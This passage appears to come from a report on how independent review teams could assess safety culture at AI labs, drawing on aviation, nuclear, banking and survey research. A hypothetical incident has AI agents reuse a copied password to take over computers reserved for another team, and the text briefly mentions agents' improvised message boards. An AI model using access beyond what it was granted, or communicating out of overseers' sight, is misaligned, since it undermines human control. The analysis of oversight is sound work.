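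Larkfield would probably resist the critic more than any other member. De Luis is a useful precedent because he had a personal reason to be angry with Boeing and the training to follow the engineering. Larkfield's critic should likewise be able to read a test report, and should be willing to sign a favourable finding if the evidence supports one. Robinson would be an interesting candidate because he knows how launches work and has given up his job to say what he thinks. People would learn little from his verdict on OpenAI, since he has already called its culture broken, but that objection would be weaker at another lab.

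Two seats out of ten for people with hands-on AI experience is not many, and the team would have to use them carefully. One way is to interview in pairs:

- The AI researcher and the sociologist take the research and safety teams.
- The release engineer and the human factors specialist take the people who deploy and monitor models.
- The psychologist and the staff representative see contractors, leavers and anyone who asks for privacy.
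- The system-safety engineer and the critic take the product and security teams.
- The chair and the former plant manager take the executives.

Interviewing one in 20 employees at a lab of 4,000 would mean 200 interviews. Five pairs of interviewers, each doing three interviews a day, would finish in about 14 working days. Watching meetings and reading messages would take much longer, and the team would need its own staff to do it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board had a staff of about 120.

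If Larkfield would accept only eight people, the former plant manager could chair, and one person might cover both human factors and system safety. The staff representative and the critic should remain separate people, even though combining the roles would save another seat. Many employees believe in their lab's work and only want it done more carefully, and they may not confide in someone who thinks the lab should close.

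## What psychology, organisational theory and human factors contribute

The sociologist, the psychologist and the human factors specialist on Larkfield's review team would each investigate differently how a failed filter test came to be described as "some noise". The sociologist would study how Larkfield divides up work, information and rewards. The psychologist would study what people there dare to say to each other, and the human factors specialist would check whether anyone could have done the job properly in the time available.

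### Organisational theory: how a company gets used to danger

The management scholar Edgar Schein divided an organisation's culture into three levels. Artefacts, at the surface, are the things a visitor can see and hear, such as open-plan desks, launch parties and release forms. Espoused values, the next level down, are what people say they believe in and what the company prints in its principles. The deepest level is basic assumptions that people no longer notice. *Can Soft Regulation Prevent Financial Crises?* (Conley, Williams and colleagues, 2019), a study of Dutch bank supervision, quotes Schein on how these assumptions form. A group solves its problems in a certain way, the solution works well enough, and newcomers learn it as the correct way to think.

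Suppose Larkfield's release software has a "stop" button (an artefact) and its handbook promises that any employee may press it (a value). If nobody has pressed it in three years because everyone assumes the chief executive's launch dates are fixed, the button and the promise make no difference. An organisational theorist looks for such mismatches by reading minutes and messages, watching ordinary work for weeks, and asking recent recruits what surprised them, since recruits can still see things their colleagues have stopped noticing.

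Vaughan's "normalisation of deviance" explains how a bad assumption can form in a company full of careful people. On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, argued against launching Challenger the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would make the boosters' rubber O-ring seals fail. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, and all seven astronauts died.

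NASA had known for years that the seals could erode in flight. Engineers had documented the damage openly, but each shuttle that came home seemed to show that it was tolerable. By 1986, according to *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026), engineers who wanted a delay had to show that the launch was unsafe, whereas previously NASA had needed to show that it was safe. Vaughan found that the people who approved the launch were competent and sincerely believed the shuttle would be fine, contrary to the popular account that managers knowingly risked the crew's lives. They had also followed the agency's procedures, so a compliance audit that week might have found very little wrong.

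Barkett and colleagues see four mechanisms behind this kind of drift, and argue that all four are now at work in AI labs. Their cases are Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A review team could turn each mechanism into a question:

| Mechanism | Earlier example | Question for an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| Production pressure | NASA's launch schedule had already slipped several times | When did a safety finding last move a release date, and by how much? |
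| False assurance from past success | Shuttles came home despite damaged seals | Which safeguards rest on the argument that the last model caused no trouble? |
| Structural secrecy, where the division of labour keeps information from people who need it | Operators at Three Mile Island dealt with minor faults informally, without systematic reports | Who reads a failed test in full, and who gets a summary? |
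| Erosion of independent oversight | Boeing employees did much of the 737 MAX safety analysis on the regulator's behalf | Who can stop a release without answering to the people who want to ship it? |

All of these cases ended in disaster, so they can't show how often the same conditions occur without one. Barkett and colleagues admit this, and also that the public evidence about AI labs, such as safety researchers resigning and companies revising their policies, fits organisations that are learning as well as ones that are drifting. They propose telling the two apart by whether a company changes its rules after getting new safety information, which would suggest learning, or after a competitor acts, which would suggest drift.

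They would run this test on published policies, but a review team could also run it on private records, which would give it many more cases. It could list every time in the past two years that Larkfield relaxed a test threshold, then check whether a new experimental result or a rival's launch had come just before. At OpenAI, a team could usefully check whether staff had grown used to the agents' improvised message boards before the attack on Hugging Face. Growing used to them in this way would be normalisation of deviance.

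*Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from past disasters, describes a more blatant way of handling bad news. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department stress-tested the bank's bonds and found them vulnerable to a rise in interest rates. The bank responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, losses on bond sales helped set off the run that brought the bank down. So a reviewer should ask a lab which tests it changed after a model had failed them. Labs often have good reasons to change a test, and the team's AI researcher would have to judge whether Larkfield's were good ones.

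#### Can good habits prevent a disaster?

Charles Perrow, a sociologist who studied Three Mile Island, thought that any system with both interactive complexity and tight coupling would sooner or later have a serious accident, even if everyone in it worked well. He called this a "normal accident". Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in ways that nobody planned and operators can't see. Tight coupling means that one step triggers the next so quickly that there is little time to intervene. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings, and the operators made decisions based on a wrong picture of the reactor.

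High-reliability theorists, among them Karlene Roberts and Karl Weick, studied organisations that run dangerous technology and have very few accidents. In their account, such organisations are preoccupied with failure. They investigate small oddities, value maintenance work, and give people overlapping duties so that they catch each other's mistakes.

Perrow started from an accident and the high-reliability theorists from organisations that had avoided them, so their different conclusions aren't surprising. Twenty years without an accident would fit either theory, since a rare accident may not have happened yet. Their real disagreement is over backups. A high-reliability theorist would usually welcome a second monitoring system, while Perrow would object that it makes the whole system harder to understand and encourages people to rely on it. Kroll and colleagues, who draw on both traditions,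 favour overlapping checks but warn that these introduce new interactions and coordination problems.

An AI lab probably needs each theory for a different part of its work. A release decision is loosely coupled because Larkfield can wait five days and lose only some money and press coverage. Better habits could help a lot there. Thousands of agents that share files and act within seconds are much closer to what Perrow feared. If the review team found that nobody at Larkfield could follow what the agents were doing, it should consider recommending fewer or slower agents rather than another training course.

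#### A culture is not something to install

Kroll and colleagues repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's complaint that engineers treat culture like an operating system that a company can install. A lab might respond to a critical review with a values workshop and a new chat channel for concerns, but Kroll and colleagues doubt that such measures change much by themselves. A junior employee can halt dangerous work only if the company has already decided to accept the short-term loss, instead of debating it each time.

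The software industry has a working example in the "error budget". A company decides in advance how much downtime it will accept from an online service, and once the service has used that up, its engineers can hold back new features. Managers can usually overrule them, but doing so has consequences, including a written post-mortem. Larkfield could set a similar limit on failed safety tests, and reviewers could then count how many times managers overruled it and read what they wrote afterwards. The comparison is imperfect because reliable services are good for business. Kroll and colleagues think that where safety conflicts with a company's long-term interests as well as its short-term ones, pressure has to come from outside.

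Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea that AI is too new for old safety lessons, and dismiss fears of disaster from hypothetical future systems as a distraction. Barkett and colleagues are more cautious about the comparison, since an engineer can measure an eroded seal but often can't tell whether a model's odd behaviour is a warning or normal. A reviewer at an AI lab would do better to start from Barkett and colleagues' position, because many staff worry about the risks that Kroll and colleagues dismiss.

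### Psychology: who speaks up, and what it costs them

One of the most useful findings for a reviewer came from a hospital study whose result looked wrong at first. Amy Edmondson joined a project on medication errors as a Harvard doctoral student. In *The Intelligent Failure that Led to the Discovery of Psychological Safety*, published in Behavioral Scientist, she writes that she wanted to build on research into aircraft crews by testing whether better teamwork in hospitals leads to fewer errors.

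Edmondson (1996), in *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, reported that across eight hospital units, detected error rates were higher where staff rated their unit and its nurse manager more highly. She concluded that the detected rate depends at least on how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them. Where errors have serious consequences, she thought willingness might be the greater influence. This willingness is part of what researchers now call psychological safety. According to the Association of American Medical Colleges, further investigation supported her explanation.

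The study covered only eight units, and units with sicker patients give more drugs, so they have more chances to make errors. The study supports the claim that error counts can mislead more strongly than the claim that good teams always report more errors.

Counts of reported incidents can mislead badly because they depend on both how many incidents occur and what share of them people report. Suppose that Larkfield's day team has 20 incidents in a quarter and reports 90% of them, while the night team has 60 and reports 10%. Managers see 18 reports from the day team and 6 from the night team, so the night team looks safer even though it had three times as many incidents. If a new manager then persuades the night team to report half of its incidents, its count rises from 6 to 30 even if the actual number of incidents stays the same.

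A bonus for low numbers would punish that manager. At the workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human and Organizational Factors in AI Risk Management* (2025), Cristina Banks of the University of California, Berkeley, warned that rewarding people for being accident-free can encourage them not to report. To separate the two numbers, a review team has to find incidents for itself. It could take 500 random agent transcripts, ask its AI researcher to mark those that someone should have reported, and check how many of them Larkfield has reports for.

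The psychologist would also ask why people keep quiet. At the same workshop, Edmondson listed rigid hierarchies and the fear of seeming incompetent or negative. The University of Washington's *Creating a Climate of Learning and Innovation in Organizations* describes how Rodney Rocha, a NASA engineer, explained after the loss of Columbia that he was "too low down" to speak up, and held a hand above his head to show how far above him the manager in charge ranked. The same article describes a study of 1,100 clinicians in which doctors generally felt safer speaking than nurses, and nurses felt safer than respiratory therapists. Patients did better in teams where psychological safety was higher overall or more equal between ranks. A reviewer should therefore compare researchers, engineers and contractors at a lab, because a healthy average could hide a group that doesn't speak up, such as the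 people who read the alerts at night.

Some companies appoint an official sceptic to make dissent easier. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which an assigned devil's advocate had limited effect when the dissent was not sincere or the rest of the group treated it as an exercise. If Larkfield has an official sceptic, the psychologist could ask about the last argument the sceptic won.

### Psychologists in the boardroom

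The Dutch central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB), has built regular inspections on this kind of psychology. After the 2008 financial crisis, it decided that checking banks' capital and compliance was not enough. Two of its staff spent seven months reading research on leadership, decision-making and corporate culture. From 2010 it recruited four organisational psychologists, two experts in managing change and two lawyers with banking experience.

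DNB's *Supervision of Behaviour and Culture* explains how an inspection works. The supervisors usually choose one important decision, such as a merger or a new product, and reconstruct how the board made it. They read the minutes and ask each director to complete a self-assessment, though some directors have instead sent a CV or a letter saying they didn't understand the questions. Interviews are the core of the method. At one institution the directors kept using the word "respect", so the supervisors asked each of them what it meant. They concluded that the directors were still getting to know each other and too polite to criticise anyone plainly.

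Late in the inspection, two supervisors sit in on a board meeting. They pay more attention to the process than to the subject, and note:

- who speaks, how often and for how long;
- whose comments change the discussion;
- whom the chair invites to speak, and whom the chair passes over;
- how people listen, including their posture and facial expressions;
- whether the board debates a decision or just ticks it off.

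Each interviewer first sorts their own evidence into patterns of behaviour. The team then compares these patterns and keeps only those that several methods support. Next, it defends its reasoning to supervisors who didn't take part, including some from the country's other financial regulator. The team then settles on a rating of red, orange or green, depending on how urgently the institution needs to change, and defends that judgement in another session. This is slow, but it gives colleagues two chances to notice whether a psychologist's dislike of a chief executive has biased the findings.

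DNB had carried out more than 50 of these assessments by 2015, and found serious cultural problems at more than half of the boards it assessed. Dominant chief executives and docile directors were a typical problem. DNB's *Moving from reflex to reflection* (2023) covers 19 banks examined since then. About half viewed their own risk culture too favourably, and about half did not sufficiently involve control functions, such as risk management, in decisions. At one bank, senior managers paid close attention to commercial successes but not to business that staff had turned down as too risky, and employees concluded that commercial success mattered more. DNB mostly inspects banks it is already worried about, so these proportions don't describe banks in general. The example still suggests asking an AI lab who thanked the last person to stop a launch for a sound reason.

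#### What the bankers objected to

Conley and colleagues interviewed 25 people, including DNB's staff, senior people at the institutions it supervises, and outside advisers. Their interviews produced several complaints:

- DNB wouldn't say what a good culture was, yet seemed to have firm views about bad ones.
- It claimed to judge by broad principles, but some bankers experienced forms, data requests and box-ticking.
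- It concentrated on the board, although one banker thought middle managers did most to change a bank.
- Some of the psychologists were young, which annoyed older directors.
- Many bankers suspected that the findings fed into a separate test of whether directors were fit to hold their jobs. DNB's staff denied any direct link, though some admitted that concerns could leak through routine information-sharing.

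Several bankers also doubted that people behaved naturally in the observed meetings. One chief executive told his colleagues that they were "acting weird" in front of the supervisors, and said his board settled its disagreements before the supervisors arrived. Others said everyone forgot about the observers within minutes.

People often dislike being judged, so the complaints don't prove that the method fails. Some of them conflict, since a precise standard for a good culture would invite more box-ticking. The complaint about concentrating on the board would be more serious at an AI lab, where much of what matters happens lower down. A study of Larkfield's directors would have missed the manager who wrote "some noise". A team could address both the focus on the board and the problem of staged meetings by attending ordinary research and release meetings for a month, because few groups can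 stage their meetings for that long.

It is still unclear whether the inspections make banks safer. Conley and colleagues found that the response to the programme was mostly positive, but judged its tangible effect unproven and doubted that it would transfer easily beyond Dutch business culture. DNB can also compel a bank to take part.

### Human factors: whether anyone could do the job as written

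Human factors specialists start with a task and the person doing it. They watch people on shift, time the work, ask them to explain their decisions, and compare the written procedure with what happens. They distrust "human error" as an explanation because it tends to end an investigation before anyone has looked at the screen, the roster or the form. Kroll and colleagues trace this attitude to early factories, where owners and machine designers blamed injuries on workers before designers learned to build safeguards into the machines.

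Staff who check alerts from an automated monitor are an obvious subject. Suppose that Larkfield's agents complete 100,000 tasks a day, and ten of these involve something serious. The monitor catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless tasks, so it produces about 1,000 false alerts and nine real ones. At three minutes each, reading them would take about 50 hours a day, but Larkfield has only one analyst on duty at a time. An analyst who closed every alert unread would be right more than 99% of the time. Most people in that job would develop alarm fatigue, the tendency to respond slowly or not at all after many false alarms, and telling them to be more vigilant wouldn't help for long.

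Automating part of the work can make the rest harder. At the National Academies workshop, Banks described a call centre that had automated its easy calls. The staff then had no easy calls to give them a rest between demanding ones, and their stress and anxiety increased. Melissa Valentine of Stanford described a study in which, as a workplace automated more tasks, fewer people had the experience to know when and how to step in. If Larkfield gives the simple alerts to a model, its analysts will face one difficult alert after another, and new analysts may never learn to recognise a simple one.

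People are also poor backups for a machine that usually works, because they stop paying close attention when they aren't in control. Kroll and colleagues discuss the Uber test car that killed a cyclist in 2018. The automated system had failed to recognise her, but prosecutors charged the safety driver. Kroll and colleagues borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure of the whole system. An employee who approves an AI agent's actions all day could easily end up in the same position.

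Handovers between shifts are another weak point. Before the Chernobyl accident, the plant postponed a safety test for many hours so that nearby factories could meet their production quotas. The late-shift operators then didn't recognise that the reactor was in a dangerous state. At an AI lab, an analyst finishing a shift may know that one alert seemed strange, but if the handover form has only a field for the number of alerts closed, the next analyst won't find out.

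Some procedures are impossible to follow. At Three Mile Island, operators had developed so many informal workarounds that they worked far outside the written rules. Barkett and colleagues point out that treating every anomaly as a possible crisis would have been unsustainable. Suppose that Larkfield's safety lead must read the full evaluation report before signing a release. The 240-page report arrives at four in the afternoon, the committee meets at nine, and reading the report takes eight hours at two minutes a page. The safety lead can delay the launch every time or sign without having read everything. An auditor who found out would record a violation, while a human factors specialist would ask who chose these times, and might suggest putting the failed tests on the first page and starting a 24-hour clock when the report arrives.

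For the people who watch alerts or sign releases, the specialist would want to know:

- how many decisions each person makes in a shift, and how long each takes;
- what is on the screen at the moment of decision, and what takes several more clicks to find;
- how often the person works late or alone;
- which steps in the procedure everyone skips;
- what happens when the team plants a known problem among the ordinary alerts.

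### An alert on a Sunday night

At ten past two one Monday morning, a Larkfield agent fixing training code copies a password into a shared file. The monitor flags it. Priya, a contractor on the Sunday night shift, closes the alert after 40 seconds as a "known pattern". She hands over at six with a note that she has closed 312 alerts. By eleven, other agents have found the password and used it to start jobs on computers reserved for another team. An engineer notices only because the machines are slow. Nobody outside the company is harmed.

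Larkfield asks a security engineer to investigate alone. He finds that the password gave access to far too many machines and that the monitor had scored the alert as low priority. He replaces the password, narrows its permissions and raises the score for similar events. This work is useful, and nobody else on the review team could have done it. He also recommends a second monitor and refresher training for Priya, whose mistake he lists as a contributing cause.

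The human factors specialist starts with the 40 seconds Priya spent on the alert. An eight-hour shift with 312 alerts allows about a minute and a half for each, so 40 seconds is not unusually careless. The procedure required her to read the agent's whole 90-page transcript, but her screen showed only the last 20 lines. Her handover form had no space for anything she was unsure about. A second monitor would give her more alerts and less time for each.

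Priya tells the psychologist that the alert bothered her. But the month before, a colleague had woken the on-call engineer over a false alarm, and the engineer had joked about it in a channel with 200 members. Priya's contract was up for renewal. The night shift had not escalated anything for six weeks, which her manager had praised, while the day shift was escalating about four alerts a week.

The sociologist looks up the alert category "known pattern". The monitoring team created it in March for agents that copied dummy passwords in a test environment, where this was harmless. The team extended the category to internal tools in May and to training code in July. Each time, someone approved the change because there had been no problems so far. The safety team might have objected, but it had stopped receiving the weekly list of closed alerts after a reorganisation in April. The monitoring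 team now reported to a manager whose main target was to keep agents running without interruption.

These findings suggest conflicting remedies. The human factors specialist wants far fewer alerts, but the sociologist points out that Larkfield got into this trouble by finding reasons to ignore alerts. The psychologist wants the company to thank people for false alarms, which would mean waking the on-call engineer more often. The team again needs the security engineer, who finds that about 200 of the 312 alerts came from one badly written rule that fires whenever an agent renames a file. Removing it would leave Priya more than four minutes for each of the others. The sociologist agrees, if the safety team approves the change and plants a few copied passwords among the alerts each month to see who calls.

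## How well outside reviewers can judge a safety culture

Reviewers who study one ignored alert can question everyone involved. Judging a whole company is harder, because a team sees only some of its people, meetings and documents and has to decide whether they are typical. Researchers have quite thoroughly tested staff surveys, which are one part of this work. Workplaces with better survey scores tend to have fewer accidents and operating problems, but the link is modest. On one Norwegian oil platform, a survey showed little sign of the weaknesses that investigators found after a gas blowout the following year.

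### From answers to a finding

Suppose the review team at Larkfield wants to know whether raising a safety concern makes any difference. It begins with a questionnaire, the only method that can reach all 4,000 employees. Overall, 82% agree that "managers here take safety concerns seriously". The team breaks the answers down by department. Agreement is 90% among researchers but only 61% among the people who deploy and monitor models, so the team decides to hold more interviews with them.

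The interviewers ask about events rather than opinions. They ask each person to describe the last concern they raised, whom they told, and what happened next. Of 60 people in deployment, 34 can describe a concern they raised. Nearly all of them say their manager listened, but only three can point to anything that changed before the release. Other reviewers sit in on 12 release meetings and hear concerns discussed at every one, usually near the end. The team also reads two years of release records, which list 41 safety findings from the last week before a launch, two of which changed the launch date.

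The survey and the meetings make Larkfield look good, but the release records make it look bad. These results are consistent if managers listen to late safety findings but almost never delay a release because of them. The team makes this its draft conclusion, rather than siding with the majority of methods, and then looks for evidence against it. The other 39 findings might have been trivial, so the AI researcher reads them all and judges 28 to be trivial, which leaves 11 that deserved more time. The conclusion now covers fewer cases but is much harder for Larkfield to dismiss.

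Triangulation works only if the pieces of evidence are independent. If six engineers describe the same cancelled test, they may all have read about it in the same chat channel, and the team should look for someone who was present when it was cancelled. Reviewers also can't learn much about practice from vaguely worded policies. Stelling and colleagues found that most AI companies' safety frameworks use phrases like "as appropriate" for major steps such as pausing development, and that it is often unclear who has the final say. A reviewer can ask who decided the last time two executives disagreed about a pause.

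Different assessment methods often produce conflicting findings. *Organisational and methodical results from a large scale assessment of safety culture* (Rolfsen, 2012) describes an assessment of Norway's national rail administration in which the questionnaire and the interviews gave different results. Rolfsen concluded that a questionnaire alone is not enough. He worked for a consultancy, which would earn more from a longer assessment, but there are also good statistical reasons to distrust a survey on its own.

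### Silent staff and small groups

Take a survey with a 60% response rate in which 75% of respondents say that it is safe to speak up. The other 40% of staff did not answer, and people who feel unsafe may be less willing to fill in a form about it. If only 45% of the silent staff would agree, the true figure for the company is:

0.60 × 75% + 0.40 × 45% = 63%

The Future of Life Institute treats 70% agreement on a similar question as best practice, so this lab would appear to pass but actually fail. The 45% is a guess. Without any assumption about the staff who didn't answer, the true figure could be anywhere from 45% (if none of them agreed) to 85% (if all of them did). A team can narrow that range by phoning a random sample of those staff and asking them the question. It can also compare response rates between groups. If 80% of researchers replied but only 30% of night-shift contractors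 did, the team should talk to the contractors before it quotes any percentage.

A good average can also hide a small group in trouble. In a lab of 1,000 people with a mean score of 4.1 out of 5, a group of 30 could average 2.3, and they might be the people who test models for dangerous capabilities. Everyone else would average about 4.16. If the 30 were as satisfied as their colleagues, the lab's mean would rise by only 0.06, too little for anyone to notice.

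Averaging across questions causes a similar problem. A lab could raise its average score by improving its training, which staff already liked, while the answers about delaying a launch stayed as bad as before.

Reviewers should also check whether the members of a group agree with each other. Culture is something people share, so an average means little where there is no shared view. Picture two teams of ten, both with an average of 3 out of 5. In the first, eight people answer 3, one answers 2 and one answers 4. In the second, five people answer 1 and five answer 5. A common index of agreement, called r<sub>wg</sub>, compares the spread of the answers with the spread that random answering would produce:

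r<sub>wg</sub> = 1 − (variance of the answers ÷ variance of random answers)

Random answers on a five-point scale have a variance of 2. The first team's variance is 0.2, so its index is 0.9, close to the maximum of 1. The second team's variance is 4, so the formula gives −1, which researchers usually treat as zero agreement. An average of 3 describes the first team well but matches nobody's answer in the second. The reviewers should find out what divides the second team, such as different managers or shifts. Strong agreement can also be a bad sign, since a whole team may agree that nobody needs to read the alerts.

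Researchers use intraclass correlations to compare many groups. One version, ICC(1), is roughly the share of variation in individual answers that comes from differences between groups. Another, ICC(2), measures how reliable each group's average is, and researchers usually want it to reach 0.70. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff at US nuclear plants. The ICC(2) passed 0.70 for the overall score and for four of its nine topics. Willingness to raise concerns was probably not among the four, because plants differed less on it than on most other topics.

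Their published figures imply an ICC(1) of only about 0.06 for the overall score, meaning that about 94% of the variation was among colleagues at the same plant. The plant averages were still fairly reliable because each came from about 46 people. If teams at an AI lab differed as little as those plants did, the average of a ten-person team would have a reliability of about 0.37, and a team would need about 40 respondents to reach 0.70. A ranking of small teams would in that case mostly reflect noise. Teams in one lab may differ more than nuclear plants do, and a review team could calculate the ICC(1) for a lab's teams before publishing any ranking.

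### What survey scores predict

In the early 2000s, a review for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission noted that evidence linking safety culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear ones. The study by Morrow and colleagues helped fill this gap. In the summer of 2010, about 100 randomly chosen people at each of 63 nuclear sites (97% of the sites operating in the country) were invited to take the survey. About 48% responded, and the researchers analysed 2,876 sets of answers. They compared each site's average with its operating and inspection records for the same year and the next.

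The table shows some of the correlations. A negative number means sites with better survey scores had fewer problems, and an asterisk marks a result that would be unlikely to arise by chance.

| Measure | Same year | Next year |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37* | −0.27* |
| Allegations that staff made to the regulator | −0.21 | −0.36* |
| Inspection findings about identifying and fixing problems | −0.37* | −0.27* |
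| Events due to human error | −0.36* | −0.22 |
| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27* | −0.45* |
| Power production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 | −0.31* |
| Staff accident rate | 0.01 | −0.25 |

A correlation of −0.30 means that survey scores account for 9% of the variation in the outcome between sites. A site in the better half on survey scores would have about a 60% chance of being in the better half on the outcome, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. A regulator could use the scores to help decide where to look first, but not to declare any one plant safe.

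The accident rate had no significant correlation with the overall survey score in either year. This fits the Baker Panel's view that slips and falls are a poor guide to whether a refinery might explode. A questioning attitude among staff was one of the more useful topics in the survey. Where staff saw less of it, more people took concerns to the regulator that year and the next.

The researchers caution that one survey and a set of correlations can't show that a better culture caused the better results. Some of the outcomes were also inspectors' judgements, and inspectors may have been harder on plants with a poor reputation. No established score separates a healthy culture from an unhealthy one, and Morrow and colleagues add that a survey is not a full assessment.

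Research on ordinary workplace injuries covers many more industries. In the meta-analysis *Workplace Safety* (Christian, Bradley-Geist and colleagues, 2009), groups with a better safety climate tended to have fewer accidents and injuries. The correlation was −0.39 across 13 results covering 421 groups, after correction for unreliable measurement. The correlation between each person's own view of the climate and that person's injuries was only −0.14, across 27 results covering 27,639 people. So a team's shared view seems to be more informative than any one member's opinion.

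At the group level, scores were linked more strongly to injuries in medical and official records (−0.42) than to injuries that staff reported themselves (−0.21, from only two results). So the link probably isn't mainly due to gloomy employees giving low scores and also remembering more injuries.

Most of those studies measured climate and injuries at about the same time, so they leave open which influenced the other. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) therefore separated studies that counted injuries after the survey from studies that counted them before it. Climate predicted later injuries with a correlation of −0.24, and injuries predicted later climate with one of −0.29, a difference the researchers call very small. People seem to revise their opinion of a workplace after someone gets hurt, so a low score may be a reaction to a recent accident, and a high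 score may partly reflect a lucky year.

Several other results from this meta-analysis would help a review team:

- Surveys predicted injuries less well over longer periods, so an old survey is weak evidence.
- Staff perceptions of management's commitment to safety were the most dependable predictor (−0.30).
- Questions about how dangerous the job is made the link look stronger than it was. Roofing is dangerous even under excellent managers.
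- The link varied widely between settings. The plausible range for the effect of climate on later injuries ran from −0.65 to 0.18, which includes no effect at all.

The injury counts were also incomplete, which may distort the results in either direction. Beus and colleagues cite a US government audit suggesting that employees fail to report up to two thirds of workplace injuries.

All of this research tested questionnaires. A full review with interviews, observation and documents might predict better, since each method can correct the others, but these studies can't show by how much.

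### The Snorre Alpha blowout

In 2004, gas escaped from a well beneath Snorre Alpha, a Norwegian oil and gas platform. According to World Oil (2008), the crew shut down production and cut the main power, and helicopters took most people to nearby platforms. About 35 stayed behind. They broke several safety rules by restoring the power, and they repeatedly tried to pump heavy drilling mud into the well until they regained control.

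In *Assessing safety culture*, Antonsen compared researchers' 2003 survey of the platform's safety culture with the reports of two investigations into the blowout. The survey and the investigations described the platform differently, and he concluded that the survey had little predictive value.

The investigators had the advantage of knowing which well had failed, so they could work backwards from it. They might have found plenty of weaknesses on a platform without a blowout too, if they had searched it as hard. A year or more had also passed since the survey. This single case can show that a survey may miss serious problems, but not how often that happens.

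World Oil's account suggests one reason a questionnaire might miss them. It attributes the loss of control to a culture of optimising business performance, which had absorbed safety-critical work. It traces the deeper causes to the demise of Saga Petroleum, the company that built the platform, ran it for eight years and drilled the problem well. Few people on the platform in 2003 could have described all that by answering tick-box questions about their supervisors. A reviewer would have had to read the well's history and ask who had approved the plans for it.

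The rescue suggests that a good safety culture involves more than following rules. World Oil credits the crew's imagination in working out what was happening and what to do, but an auditor could list the same decisions as violations. To judge them, a review team would need someone who understood drilling and could tell whether the crew had a safer option.

### Objections to the idea of safety culture

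Some critics see a more basic problem than the questionnaires. The sociologists Andrew Hopkins and Susan Silbey have both criticised how people use the idea of safety culture. One objection is that it can shift blame to staff. A company that announces its refinery has a poor safety culture may send the operators on a course about attitudes while the executives who cut the maintenance budget carry on as before. A related objection is that talk of shared values can hide differences in power and resources. For example, a contractor and a chief executive may both value safety, but only the chief executive can postpone a launch.

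In *The constitution and effects of safety culture as an object*, Henriqson and colleagues criticize talk of a good safety culture for often presupposing that people agree about values and risks. The nuclear survey partly supports this criticism, because most of the variation was among people at the same plant. But the survey also shows that researchers can test for agreement instead of assuming it, and plants did differ from each other by more than chance would explain.

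Norway's petroleum rules have mentioned a culture of health, safety and environment since 2001, so the country has had time to see what happens when a regulator adopts the idea. *Culture as a tool and stumbling block for learning* (2015) warns that blaming a "poor" culture in an accident report can end the search for causes too early. Blaming culture may also have encouraged companies to respond by enforcing compliance. After Snorre Alpha, that could have meant imposing more rules on workers like those who had saved the platform, while asking fewer questions about how the company planned its wells.

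*Regulating the intangible* gives a more favourable account of the Norwegian experience. It accepts that a regulator can't command a company to have a good culture, but reports that putting safety culture into the rules drew attention to informal habits and to how the whole system worked, and made both the regulator and the industry better able to deal with them. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017), in *Safety Culture*, likewise describe the concept as an attempt to capture social and organisational influences on safety. Without a concept like this, investigators might go back to looking only for broken parts and careless operators.

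Both sides have a point, and a review team can address much of the criticism by wording its findings carefully. If the team wrote "The night shift has a poor safety culture", it would put the blame on Priya, the contractor who closed the alert about the copied password. It could instead write "Night staff have about 90 seconds per alert, see only the last 20 lines of each transcript and depend on their manager for a new contract", which describes the same shift and shows Larkfield what to change. Before publishing a finding, the team could delete the word "culture" and check that the sentence still identifies who does what and who can change it. Kroll and colleagues list conditions that reviewers can document this way, including permanent rush work, weak internal controls and an unwillingness to hear bad news.

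### What changes at an AI lab

The statistics above depend on having many similar workplaces. Stelling and colleagues found only 12 companies with published safety frameworks. With 12 labs, a correlation would have to reach about 0.58 to be statistically significant, far above the typical figures for nuclear plants. Detecting a true correlation of 0.30 with reasonable confidence would take about 85 labs. Morrow and colleagues describe an earlier study with this problem, in which the correlations across 13 offshore installations pointed in the expected direction but none was significant.

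Researchers could instead compare teams within one lab, which might have a hundred or more. That would help answer questions about local managers or shift patterns. But all the teams share a chief executive and a launch calendar, so the comparison couldn't show whether either was the problem. This is a serious gap, because management's commitment was the best predictor of injuries.

Labs also have no useful injury counts, since few people get hurt training models. This may matter less than it seems, because in the nuclear study the survey had clearer links with unplanned shutdowns and inspection findings than with staff accidents. A lab could count comparable events, such as emergency withdrawals of a model, agents that exceeded their permissions, or planted alerts that nobody escalated. But US nuclear plants all report to the same regulator and industry body, while AI labs may differ on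 whether an event is an incident or an ordinary bug.

The harm from a lab's mistakes will usually fall on people outside it. A refinery worker who sees a colleague burned has strong reason to reconsider whether the site is safe, which is probably part of why injuries change safety climate scores. If someone in another country uses a model to commit fraud, the engineers who released it may never find out. Staff could therefore keep rating their lab highly through a long series of failures. Before running a survey, reviewers might collect complaints and incident reports from outside the lab, then ask staff how many of these cases they had heard of.

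Staff turnover makes old results even less useful. Suppose a lab surveys 1,000 people, and over the next year 250 of them leave while the total grows to 1,500. Only half of the current staff were there for the survey. A better score on a second survey might mean the lab had improved, its unhappiest people had left, or the newcomers hadn't yet seen a difficult launch. To tell these apart, the team could compare the two sets of answers from people who took both surveys, if it could match them without revealing who those people were.

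Finally, many people at AI labs design tests for a living and will immediately recognise a survey question about psychological safety. Employees who own shares might answer generously before a stock market listing, while those who want the lab to slow down might answer harshly. Neither group would have to lie, because "somewhat agree" can fit a wide range of views.

Engineers would find it especially easy to guess the desired answer to questions about personal virtue. In the nuclear survey, statements such as "It is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns" averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with how a plant performed. Reviewers would do better to ask, "Of the last five late safety findings you know about, how many moved a release date?" An engineer can still guess which answer their boss would prefer, but the team can check it against the release records.

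## How reviewers are qualified, trained and accredited

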